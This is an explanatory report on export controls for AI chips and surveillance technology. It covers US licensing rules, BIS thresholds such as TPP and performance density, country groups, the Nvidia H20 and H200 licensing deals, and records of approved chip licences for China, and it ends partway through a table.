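# Export controls on AI chips and surveillance technology to authoritarian states: the legal instruments and their enforcement record

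## What an export control is and how it reaches a sale

An export control is a law that requires a seller to get a government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technology abroad. The permission is called an export licence, and it often comes with conditions on who may hold the item and how they may use it. AI chips and surveillance systems mostly fall under the rules for dual-use items, which have both civilian and military or security uses. These rules are separate from the older controls on weapons. A chip used to train a model that reads X-rays, for example, can also be used to train one that picks out faces in a crowd.

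No major export control law uses "authoritarian state" as a legal category, although people often describe these controls as a way to keep technology from such states. To decide whether a sale needs a licence, officials look at the item, the destination, the buyer, the use and, in some systems, the risk to human rights. These tests can clear a sale to a dictatorship or restrict one to a democracy.

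### Who writes the rules

In the United States, export controls are governed by the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises the work of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a Commerce Department agency. BIS writes the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), handles licence applications under them and investigates violations. The State Department licenses most weapons under separate rules. The Act exempts BIS from the usual duty to publish a draft rule and invite comments, so the rules can change between one shipment and the next. One rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), took effect on 10 July, four days before it was published.

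In the European Union, Regulation (EU) 2021/821, the Dual-Use Regulation, sets common rules for exports and related activities such as brokering and technical assistance (Pitet 2025, *The European Union Updates Its Control List of Dual-Use Items*). Its Annex I is a single list of items that need a licence to leave the Union, but national authorities decide individual applications.

Britain's Export Control Act 2002 empowers ministers to make control orders. The Export Control Joint Unit handles the licences, including open general licences, which any exporter who meets the published terms may use without a separate application. The unit added one in September 2026 to simplify defence trade with close partners, according to a notice in Mr. Sanctions' trade restrictions blog, *September 10, 2026* (2026).

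### Five questions about a server

Suppose a manufacturer in Texas sells a rack of servers to a reseller in Singapore, and the reseller already has a customer, the interior ministry of a third country. Whether the sale needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and whose law reaches it. The first four questions come from BIS's *Part 732*, the part of the EAR that sets out the steps an exporter should follow. (BIS has a different fifth question, about support for weapons proliferation through things like financing and freight forwarding. It treats the reach of the law as a preliminary step.)

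The manufacturer starts by finding the server on the Commerce Control List, the US list of dual-use items. Each entry has a code, the export control classification number (ECCN), and lists the reasons for the control, such as national security or missile technology. A server full of advanced AI chips has its own strict entry, while an ordinary office server usually falls under one that requires a licence for only a few destinations. Items subject to the EAR that no entry describes are classed as EAR99 and usually ship without a licence. The manufacturer classifies the server itself, though it can ask BIS for a ruling. A mistake in classification does not excuse it from getting a required licence.

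For the second question, the EAR use the country of ultimate destination, which is the ministry's, so Singapore hardly matters. The manufacturer takes the reasons for control from the ECCN and checks them against that country's row in the Country Chart. An X under any of those reasons means that the sale needs a licence, unless a licence exception covers it. A few embargoed countries, including Iran and North Korea, are outside the chart and have their own rules. The same server can therefore need a licence for one country's interior ministry but not for another's.

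BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign parties that it reasonably believes are involved in activities against US national security or foreign policy, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved. A sale to a listed party can need a licence even when the same sale to an unlisted party would not, so the manufacturer has to check the reseller as well as the ministry. The International Trade Administration's *Burma Country Commercial Guide* points exporters to a single file that merges eleven screening lists from the Commerce, State and Treasury departments. An interior ministry raises a further difficulty because it often runs the national police, which the EAR count as a military end user for certain countries. For some buyers, BIS applies a presumption of denial, which means it refuses applications unless there is a strong reason to approve.

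An item that is on no control list can still be controlled because of its intended use. BIS's restrictions on end uses and end users generally cover everything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items, though some are narrower. Restrictions that reach unlisted items are called catch-all controls. Whether they apply depends largely on what the seller knows. The Federal Register's *Burma* (2021) describes the EAR's military end-use rule, which requires a licence when the exporter has "knowledge" that the item is meant, entirely or in part, for a military use or user.

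A sale through a reseller is weakest at this point, because the manufacturer may know only what the reseller tells it. BIS publishes a list of "red flags" that should prompt an exporter to ask more questions, and its officers can visit a buyer before or after shipment. Diversion occurs when the servers still reach a buyer or country for which nobody obtained the required licence.

More than one country's law may apply to a sale. US law still applies to American goods abroad. When the reseller in Singapore sends the servers on, that is a re-export, and the reseller has to work through the EAR much as the manufacturer did, whatever Singapore's own law requires. The EAR also cover some goods made elsewhere. A server assembled in Germany is subject to them if controlled US parts make up more than a set minimum share of it. It may also be subject to them under the foreign direct product rule,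 which covers certain foreign goods made with US technology, software or equipment. The German seller may then need licences from both the German authorities and BIS. A foreign-made server that meets neither test is outside the EAR, even if the buyer is a repressive ministry.

If the answers mean that the sale needs a licence, the manufacturer applies for one, and the government may approve the application, refuse it or approve it with conditions.

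### Where the lists come from

The American, European and British control lists are similar because governments draft large parts of them together. The main forum for conventional arms and dual-use items is the Wassenaar Arrangement, based in Vienna. Its predecessor was COCOM, a Cold War committee through which Western allies kept strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. COCOM's 17 members began talks on a successor in November 1993 and reached agreement in December 1995, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. The new body admitted Russia, which had been a target of COCOM's controls.

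Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on lists of items to control, including some surveillance tools, and each government then writes those lists into its own law. The Arrangement itself has no power over any sale. Members cannot veto one another's exports or review them beforehand, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes. China, Israel and Belarus are not members. Changes to the lists require consensus, so any of the 42 members can block one.

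Russia's ability to block decisions in the Wassenaar Arrangement has been a serious problem since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, reports that Russia vetoed several additions to the control lists. Russia has also held up new members, if a Montenegrin government document quoted in The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025) is accurate. American and allied officials discussed a "Wassenaar minus one" without Russia, according to WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia’s exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024), but Russia was still a member a year later.

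The Wassenaar Arrangement is still updating its controls, but more slowly than before. The changes highlighted in its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) are modest. At the December 2025 plenary, members revised entries on lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes, and dropped some temperature sensors that no longer had military significance. The damage is in emerging technologies, where Russia has blocked new controls, according to the law firm Covington's *The EU's strategic use of sanctions and export controls in 2026* (2026).

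This mattered especially in the EU, because the Dual-Use Regulation gives the European Commission little room to add items that the international groups have not agreed on. Several member states have therefore adopted their own national lists. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* names France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden, and warns that their lists may differ. The same machine could therefore need an export licence in one EU country but not in another.

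The Commission has since partly bypassed the veto. Member states committed, as members of Wassenaar, to control the extra items uniformly, and the Commission added those items to Annex I. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) counts seven uses of its delegated powers between September 2021 and December 2025. Six amended the list of items, and the other removed Russia from a set of general licences. Parliament and the Council have two months to object to a list update (Baker McKenzie, 2025). The latest update adds some advanced computing circuits, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). It was officially published on 19 November 2026, according to AEB's *Check your material master*.

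### Embargoes and sanctions

An arms embargo is easy to confuse with an export control, but it concerns weapons. In the United States, it is a standing policy of denying licences for defence articles and services to a particular country, sometimes with exceptions. The US arms regulations, which FindLaw reproduces, give several grounds for an embargo: a UN Security Council measure, support for terrorism, or a judgement that the exports would not serve world peace and US foreign policy.

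Financial sanctions concern people and money. The US Treasury can freeze the property of named persons, and some of its programmes are much broader. RPI, an American university, warns staff in its guidance that they may not transfer anything of value to anyone in Iran, apart from small gifts and humanitarian aid.

An arms embargo on the ministry's country does not itself stop the sale of the rack of servers, since an ordinary server is not a weapon. An export control may require a licence for the sale. If the Treasury has frozen the ministry's property, the Texan manufacturer generally cannot deal with the ministry at all, even to sell it office chairs. Governments can use all three measures together, as the United States did with Myanmar after the 2021 military coup.

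### Country groups and what they track

An arms embargo indirectly affects dual-use goods through the way BIS groups countries. Group A contains several sets of favoured countries. Group D has five columns, and a country can appear in more than one: D:1 for national security concerns, D:2 for nuclear concerns, D:3 for chemical and biological concerns, D:4 for missile concerns, and D:5 for countries under a US arms embargo. Being in Group D can rule out licence exceptions, add licence requirements or make refusal more likely.

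BIS copies the members of D:5 from the State Department's embargo list, and the State Department's version prevails where the two differ, according to BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740—Country Groups*. Cambodia effectively left D:5 when the State Department lifted its embargo in November 2025, citing Cambodia's pursuit of peace and security, renewed defence cooperation and work against transnational crime. BIS updated its table three months later through its *Conforming Change to the Export Administration Regulations for Cambodia* (2026). The State Department did not have to find that Cambodia had become more democratic, but the country stayed in D:1 and under the military end-user rules. Washington has since also taken Syria off the list of countries under a comprehensive policy of denial, according to Hadawe's *US revises defense trade policy toward Syria, ending blanket denial policy*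 (2026).

The rest of Group D doesn't match regime type any better. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) lists Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy, only in D:3 and D:4, while Israel is in D:2, D:3 and D:4, and Taiwan is in D:3. That edition also put Cyprus, an EU member state, in D:5 with China and North Korea, though the current table no longer lists Cyprus there.

Events inside a country can still change its country group. A 2021 rule in the Federal Register put Myanmar into Country Group D:1 as an explicit response to the coup. But Myanmar had been in D:5 throughout the preceding years of elected government, so that listing was not a judgment on how its rulers had come to power.

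China and the United Arab Emirates show the clearest contrast. China is a one-party state and is in D:1, D:3, D:4 and D:5. The UAE is a federation of hereditary monarchies and has never been in D:5 in either table. In July 2026 BIS also removed it from D:3 and D:4 and placed it in A:5, a favoured group that includes Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom. In the Federal Register, BIS cited a close military and commercial partnership and the UAE's own work on export controls. UAE government agencies can now receive advanced AI chips without a licence, although the separate rules on end uses and end users still bind the seller. If the interior ministry in the example were in Abu Dhabi, the manufacturer could probably ship it a rack of AI servers on those terms, but it would need a licence to ship the same servers to a ministry in Beijing.

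## Which AI chips need a US licence, and for which countries

BIS lists advanced AI chips under ECCN 3A090 and general-purpose computers that contain them under ECCN 4A090, so a server bound for China can need a licence because of the chips inside it. BIS defines the chips by computing power rather than product name. It gives a formula and sets thresholds, so a seller can usually work out from a datasheet whether a chip is covered. Whether a sale needs a licence then depends on the destination and on where the buyer's parent company has its headquarters.

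### How BIS scores a chip

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP). BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, which is most of the work in running a neural network. Chip makers count this as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS normally equals the TOPS or teraflops figure on a chip's datasheet.

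Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. Chips run faster on shorter numbers, and the formula roughly cancels that advantage. In BIS's example, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, or with 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts. Datasheets often advertise a higher speed for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros, but the formula uses only the speed without that shortcut.

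The other measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres. A die is a single piece of silicon, and only dies with modern, non-planar transistors count towards the area. BIS added this measure because buyers could otherwise get round a limit on TPP by using a larger number of smaller chips.

| Entry | What falls under it |
|---|---|
| 3A090.a | Chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92 |
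| 3A090.b | Chips with a TPP from 2,400 to just under 4,800 and a density from 1.6 to just under 5.92, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.c | High-bandwidth memory that delivers more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre |

The thresholds for processors date from October 2023. The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary of the rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists no change to the thresholds.

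A chip that its maker neither designs nor markets for data centres is outside 3A090.a and 3A090.b unless its TPP is 4,800 or more. This excludes most chips in phones and home computers, but it did not exclude Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card with a TPP above that threshold.

### Two Nvidia chips

Nvidia's H100 was the standard chip for training large AI models in 2023. The datasheet lists 1,979 teraflops for sparse 16-bit calculations in the version for large servers. TPP is calculated from the dense figure, which is half that, about 989. Multiplying it by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the threshold for 3A090.a. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 19, which would also put it under 3A090.a.

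Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market after the October 2023 thresholds came out. Its published speed is 148 teraflops on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 2,368. Another two teraflops would have raised the TPP to 2,400 and brought the chip under 3A090.b. Chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more must also stay below a density of 3.2 to avoid control. The H20's density is about 2.9 because Nvidia used the H100's large die with much of the computing circuitry switched off, and the idle silicon still counts as area. At the same speed, a die smaller than 740 square millimetres would have put the H20 under control.

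The H20 has about 15% of the H100's computing power as measured by TPP. But TPP leaves out memory, and the H20 reads from its memory at about 4 terabytes per second, faster than the standard H100. Memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed when a trained model is producing text, so the H20 was a weak chip for training models but a good one for running them.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send the H20 to China and the other countries in Country Group D:5, or to companies with headquarters there. According to Nvidia's filing to investors, the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth, and the government was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia expected charges of up to $5.5 billion.

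BIS can impose a licence requirement by notifying one company, without changing the published list. Nvidia needed a licence for the H20 even though the chip was below every threshold in 3A090. A seller's calculation can therefore show that a chip is on the list, but a chip that scores below the thresholds may still need a licence.

### Servers and memory

Few customers buy bare chips, and ECCN 4A090 covers computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain chips controlled under 3A090. In comments on the first version, one company asked BIS to exempt machines with only one controlled chip. BIS refused, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), because exporters could then have avoided the control by putting chips into larger products.

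The entry is for general-purpose computers, so a DNA sequencer or a network security appliance does not fall under it merely because it contains a powerful chip. Many servers also encrypt data, which can put them in a different part of the control list, so BIS added a paragraph ending in ".z" to nine other ECCNs. A server classed as encryption equipment goes into the .z paragraph if its chips meet the 3A090 thresholds, and it faces the same regional controls as the chips. Exporters must print these classifications on the commercial invoice, partly so that a foreign buyer knows that US rules apply to any resale.

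High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another beside the processor. Without it, a fast AI processor is idle much of the time because data arrives too slowly. 3A090.c controls memory whose bandwidth, divided by the area of its package or stack, exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A stack of HBM3, the generation in the H100, delivers about 819 gigabytes per second from roughly 110 square millimetres, or about 7 per square millimetre. The control applies to memory sold separately, but not to memory already packaged with a chip whose main job is processing, so the memory in an H20 did not bring the H20 under 3A090.c.

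### What each rule changed

BIS created the 3A090 and 4A090 controls in October 2022, and they applied at first to China. The same rule required licences for certain work by Americans in support of Chinese chip production (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2022). BIS gave almost no notice, and later argued that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts for supercomputers and obtain key chipmaking machines.

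BIS's stated reasons were national security and foreign policy. It was mainly concerned with nuclear and other advanced weapons, but it also mentioned high-tech surveillance. It later cited the Chinese authorities' use of technology against Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. The formula does not take surveillance into account, so a Chinese hospital needs a licence for an H100 just as a Chinese police bureau does.

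The first version of the controls covered a chip only if it combined high computing power with very fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but kept most of the computing power of the chips they replaced. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and added one for performance density. BIS said it had learned that some uncontrolled chips were nearly as good for training AI models as the controlled ones.

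The 2023 rule also extended the controls beyond China, because BIS was worried about chips reaching China through other countries. It required licences for every destination in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, unless the country was also in A:5 or A:6, two groups of favoured partners. An exporter needed a licence for Saudi Arabia, for example, but not for Israel, which is also in A:6. BIS adopted a presumption of approval for most of the added countries and a presumption of denial for D:5 and Macau.

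Less sensitive chips can qualify for a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing. It covers data-centre chips in 3A090.b, and gaming chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. An exporter using it for China tells BIS in advance, and can go ahead if the government raises no objection within 25 days. The exception is not available for military buyers.

By then China was trying to make more of its own AI chips, which required imported memory and chipmaking machines. The December 2024 rule added the control on high-bandwidth memory. It also created eight new ECCNs and revised eight others, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the aim as delaying China's development of advanced AI and impairing its domestic chip industry.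 The licence requirement for memory applies only to Macau and Country Group D:5, so it covers fewer destinations than the one for processors.

Another gap was at foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. A foundry may not know what a design is for, and a customer who wants a controlled chip has an incentive to understate its performance. In January 2025 BIS introduced what lawyers call the foundry due diligence rule. It requires foundries and chip packagers to presume that a logic chip made at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or with non-planar transistors, is a 3A090.a chip for data centres.

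A foundry can overcome the presumption with a datasheet or similar statement from a chip designer that BIS has approved or authorised. A statement from any other customer is not enough on its own, and the number of transistors in the finished chip must be confirmed by either the foundry, if it packages the chip outside Macau and the D:5 countries, or a packaging company on BIS's approved list. The limit is 30 billion transistors (an H100 has 80 billion), rising to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029 for chips without high-bandwidth memory.

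The AI Diffusion Rule came out in the same month, in the last days of the Biden administration. It would have required a licence to send 3A090.a chips anywhere in the world, with treatment that varied by country tier, and it created a control on the weights of some AI models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but BIS did not formally rescind it until November 2026. The worldwide licence requirement therefore stayed in the regulations for 18 months after the announcement.

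These rules are hard even for specialists. One commenter on the 2022 version thought only a small group of people could fully understand it. BIS disagreed, but simplified the calculation. In February 2025, BIS corrected the licence table for 3A090. The first line was meant for 3A090.a, but the January text applied it to the whole entry *except* 3A090.a.

### Chips made in Taiwan

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but TSMC makes most of the advanced ones in Taiwan. A chip can go from there to a server factory and then to a customer without entering the United States. The foreign direct product rule brings such chips under the EAR.

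The version for advanced computing has two main conditions. The chip, or the product containing it, must meet the thresholds in 3A090, 4A090 or the related .z paragraphs. It must also be the product of certain US technology or software, or of a plant whose major equipment is a product of that technology or software. Advanced foundries depend on American design software and production machines, so a TSMC chip that meets the thresholds will normally meet the second condition too, whether or not its designer is American.

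The rule also has a destination test. In 2023 BIS extended it from China to the other countries in D:1, D:4 and D:5, with the same exclusions for favoured partners. The AI Diffusion Rule made the test worldwide, and Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept this scope when it rescinded most of the rest of that rule. Some sales within this scope still need no licence. A chip that TSMC makes for a German customer can be subject to the EAR without needing a licence for Germany, but if the customer resells it to a company in China, that re-export needs one.

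### The headquarters test

A Chinese company can also buy chips through a subsidiary abroad and use them there. In 2023 BIS cited credible reports that Chinese firms were doing this and introduced a test based on ownership. An advanced chip needs a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever the buyer is located. Selling such a chip to a Tencent-owned data-centre company in Malaysia therefore requires a licence.

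The test also applies to Myanmar's companies, since Myanmar is in D:5, but not to a Saudi company in Malaysia. To comply, an exporter must know who ultimately owns its customer. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) advises exporters to trace the beneficial owners of customers in every country.

In May 2026 a dispute broke out in Washington over whether the test had lapsed for the most powerful chips. BIS had originally put the test in section 744.23 of the EAR, which deals with end uses and end users. The AI Diffusion Rule moved the part about the most powerful chips into section 742.6, as part of the new worldwide licence requirement. A few months later BIS said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The test for the weaker 3A090.b chips was still in section 744.23, so the rules could be read as stricter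 for weak chips than for strong ones.

BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), published on 31 May, confirmed that exporters still needed a licence to sell the most powerful chips to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. BIS reasoned that this requirement dated from 2023, and that it had stopped enforcing only the new requirements introduced by the AI Diffusion Rule. A spokesperson repeated the point to Quartz (2026). Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that an anonymous memo, "The floodgates have quietly opened", had begun circulating in Washington two days before the guidance came out.

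The think tank FDD (2026) argued that the Commerce Department had left a loophole for American sellers by failing to clarify whether the requirement was still active. Administration officials disagreed among themselves about whether their policy had left a loophole, according to Tech Times' account of Bloomberg's reporting.

BIS probably has the better argument on the text, because nobody had repealed the requirement and an announcement about enforcement does not change a regulation. But the confusion was reasonable. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* notes that BIS said in 2025 its officials had been told not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which by then contained the test for the strongest chips. The guidance also let genuine data-centre operators keep using and servicing their chips until further notice. BIS presumably expected that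 some had received chips without the necessary licence.

Nobody has established how many chips Chinese companies bought this way. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy AI chips* includes a claim of hundreds of thousands. FDD says the number is unclear, but that orders to Southeast Asia, where many Chinese subsidiaries are, surged over the previous year. Data-centre construction was booming generally at the time, so the surge is weak evidence of how many chips went to Chinese firms.

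The move between sections also changed what the government has to prove. The original end-user control applied only if the exporter knew that the buyer was Chinese-owned. Section 742.6 has no such condition, and Hogan Lovells warns that BIS could now penalise an exporter who unknowingly sold one of the most powerful chips to a Chinese-owned subsidiary. In June, BIS confirmed in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that the guidance also covered servers and other products containing those chips.

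Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms could use the same loophole to buy made-to-order advanced AI chips from TSMC, and that the guidance left unclear whether BIS was enforcing the foundry rule. The November 2026 rule partly answered this by keeping the presumption about modern logic chips and leaving foundries fewer ways to overcome it when the designer is in a place that needs a licence for AI chips.

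### Five more countries

The headquarters test does not help if a seller does not know that a chip is going to China, or if a buyer with no Chinese parent intends to pass it on. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS added a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the National Security Adviser.

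The rule uses "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" because an executive order adopted the new terms. An "advanced SI semiconductor" is still a chip that meets the thresholds in 3A090, whether or not it has anything to do with superhuman AI. Unusually, the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, according to the BIS press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

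A large exemption from the five-country requirement covers chips for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, as long as the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. An American cloud company therefore does not need a licence under this provision to equip a data centre in Malaysia, but a Malaysian, Japanese or French company does. The exemption spares American firms much of the paperwork and may also give them an advantage in those markets. BIS seems to think American owners are less likely to let the chips go to China, though they can also be deceived.

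Since November 2026, an exporter of the most powerful AI chips has needed a licence in these cases:

- The destination is in D:1, D:4 or D:5 and is not also in A:5 or A:6.
- The destination is one of the five named countries and the buyer does not qualify for the American exemption.
- The buyer, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in D:5 or Macau, wherever the chips are going.
- The exporter knows that the chips are for a data centre, in any country, that will supply large amounts of computing power to such companies.

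Licence exceptions and the other end-use and end-user controls still apply.

The five countries have little in common politically, and one, Brazil, is a large democracy. BIS has warned that it may also act against governments that tolerate evasion of the new rule, with measures such as import restrictions, new licence requirements and a less favourable place in the US country groups.

### What the allies control

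The EU, Britain, Japan and the Netherlands have focused their controls more on the machines and technology for making chips. The Dutch company ASML is the leading maker of the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon. Since September 2023 the Netherlands has required export licences for some of ASML's advanced machines, and it extended the requirement to two older models a year later. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. Britain added national controls on quantum computers and some advanced semiconductor technology in 2024. The EU's export control list now includes some advanced computing circuits as well as chipmaking equipment.

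The United States has coordinated some of these controls with its allies. In September 2024 it introduced controls on quantum computers and other advanced technology after what BIS described as "extensive discussions with international partners". But none of these allies has an equivalent of the worldwide foreign direct product rule for AI chips. Each mainly controls exports from its own territory. For an Nvidia chip made in Taiwan and sold to a buyer in Malaysia, US law matters much more than the European, British or Japanese control lists.

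## How licences for AI chips have been granted and refused

The US departments of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy review applications to export AI chips. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the process and issues any licence. The departments have a lot of discretion, and US policy on selling Nvidia's chips to China changed direction twice in 2025.

### From application to decision

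An executive order from 1995 and the EAR set the timetable for reviewing licence applications. BIS has nine days to check an application and send it to the other departments, which then have 30 days to recommend approval or refusal. If a department doesn't reply in that time, BIS assumes it agrees.

If the departments disagree, the case goes to an Operating Committee chaired by a Commerce official. The chair hears the departments' views and then decides, without needing a majority. A department that objects has five days to appeal to a panel of assistant secretaries, which decides by vote. Further appeals go to a cabinet-level board and finally to the President. The whole process should take at most 90 days, not counting time BIS spends waiting for, for example, an applicant's answers or an inspection of the buyer.

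Export licence applications for China took an average of 77 days in the 2022 fiscal year, compared with about 40 for all applications, according to official testimony reported by Shepardson. The government approved 69.9% of the China applications. The rest include applications that BIS returned without a decision, so the refusal rate was lower than 30%. These figures cover every kind of dual-use item, so they are weak evidence of how applications for AI chips were decided. Exporters also tend not to apply when they expect a refusal.

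BIS can attach conditions to a licence, such as a ban on resale or a duty to report where the goods are. Licences usually last four years, and exporters leave many partly unused, according to a BIS statement quoted by VnExpress. The value of approved licences can therefore be much higher than that of the goods shipped. Suppliers to Huawei, which was already on the Entity List, received 113 licences worth $61 billion between November 2020 and April 2021.

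The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023) explains that section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act protects licence information from disclosure, though the bureau gives it to the leaders of the relevant congressional committees on request. What little the public knows about chip licences comes mostly from company filings, leaks and occasional releases by Congress. The largest release came on 19 November 2026, when Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published records of AI chip licences for China.

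### The H20 and the 15% deal

In July 2025, three months after the government began requiring licences for the H20, Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the H20 as only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and linked the decision to trade talks with China over rare earths.

In August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the US government 15% of their revenue from selling Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 chips in China. He said he had first asked for 20%.

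Lawyers raised two objections to the government taking a percentage of chip sales in exchange for export licences. The Export Control Reform Act forbids the government to charge a fee in connection with a licence application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour tax on exported goods because it depended on the value of the cargo rather than on the exporter's use of the harbour. A percentage of sales has the same problem. The government could reply that the companies had agreed to pay, but an agreement is hardly voluntary if the licence depends on it. No court settled the question, partly because the companies with the best grounds to sue also wanted the licences.

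Later that month Nvidia told investors that the government had not published any regulation implementing the arrangement. Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20, so there was soon little revenue to share. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

### The January 2026 rule

In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 chip to China. The H200 has nearly seven times the H20's computing power but is a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Nvidia agreed to give the US government 25% of its H200 sales in China, according to *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026).

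BIS changed its review policy for exports of such chips to China on 15 January 2026 with a rule in the Federal Register (2026). It had previously applied a presumption of denial, but it now reviews applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well under both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS seems to have chosen the TPP limit to include it. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, is far above that limit at about 36,000.

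To qualify for case-by-case review, the exporter has to certify, among other things, that:

- sales to China will not delay American customers' orders or take foundry capacity away from them;
- the total computing power of that model sent to China and Macau is no more than half of what American customers have received since its launch;
- the chips are not for military or weapons users, and neither those users nor parties on the Entity List will have remote access to them;
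- the buyer has described its physical security and how it screens customers, and has named any intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places;
- a buyer that rents out computing power will not pass models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without BIS's permission;
- an independent American laboratory will test samples from every shipment in the United States.

The cap of one half is looser than it appears because it counts all American sales since launch, so a chip that sold well in the United States for two years starts with a large allowance. Several of the other conditions depend on what the Chinese buyer tells the exporter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can check those statements, but it had previously called relying only on particular entities and case-by-case reviews a less durable and effective approach (BIS, 2024).

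The rule covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. Alibaba's data centre in Beijing can therefore qualify for case-by-case review, while its subsidiary in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial for the same chip. BIS presumably wanted to keep the exception narrow, but chips are no easier to monitor in Beijing than in Malaysia.

Direct shipments from Taiwan to China also still face a presumption of denial. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips into the United States before sending them to China. This allows the laboratory to test them and the government to collect its money. In the same week, Trump imposed a 25% tariff on the chips, which Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) describes as part of the China arrangement.

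The Constitution allows tariffs on imports, so this version is easier to defend than the 15% deal. But a court might still treat a tariff on goods that enter the country only to be re-exported as a tax on exports.

The conditions do little about repression within China. The ban on military users also covers the national police, so they should not get the chips or rent time on them. But none of the conditions mentions censorship, so a social media company can use an H200 to remove political posts.

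### What BIS approved and what arrived

Companies applied to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). This does not mean that BIS refused the other 2.5 million, since some applications may have been pending or returned. The approvals run from December 2025 to May 2026, and the tables are dated 11 May, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). It lists these quantities, which cover about two-thirds of the total:

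| Buyer, including subsidiaries | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | – |
| DiDi | – | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | – | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | – |
| BYD | 4,000 | – |

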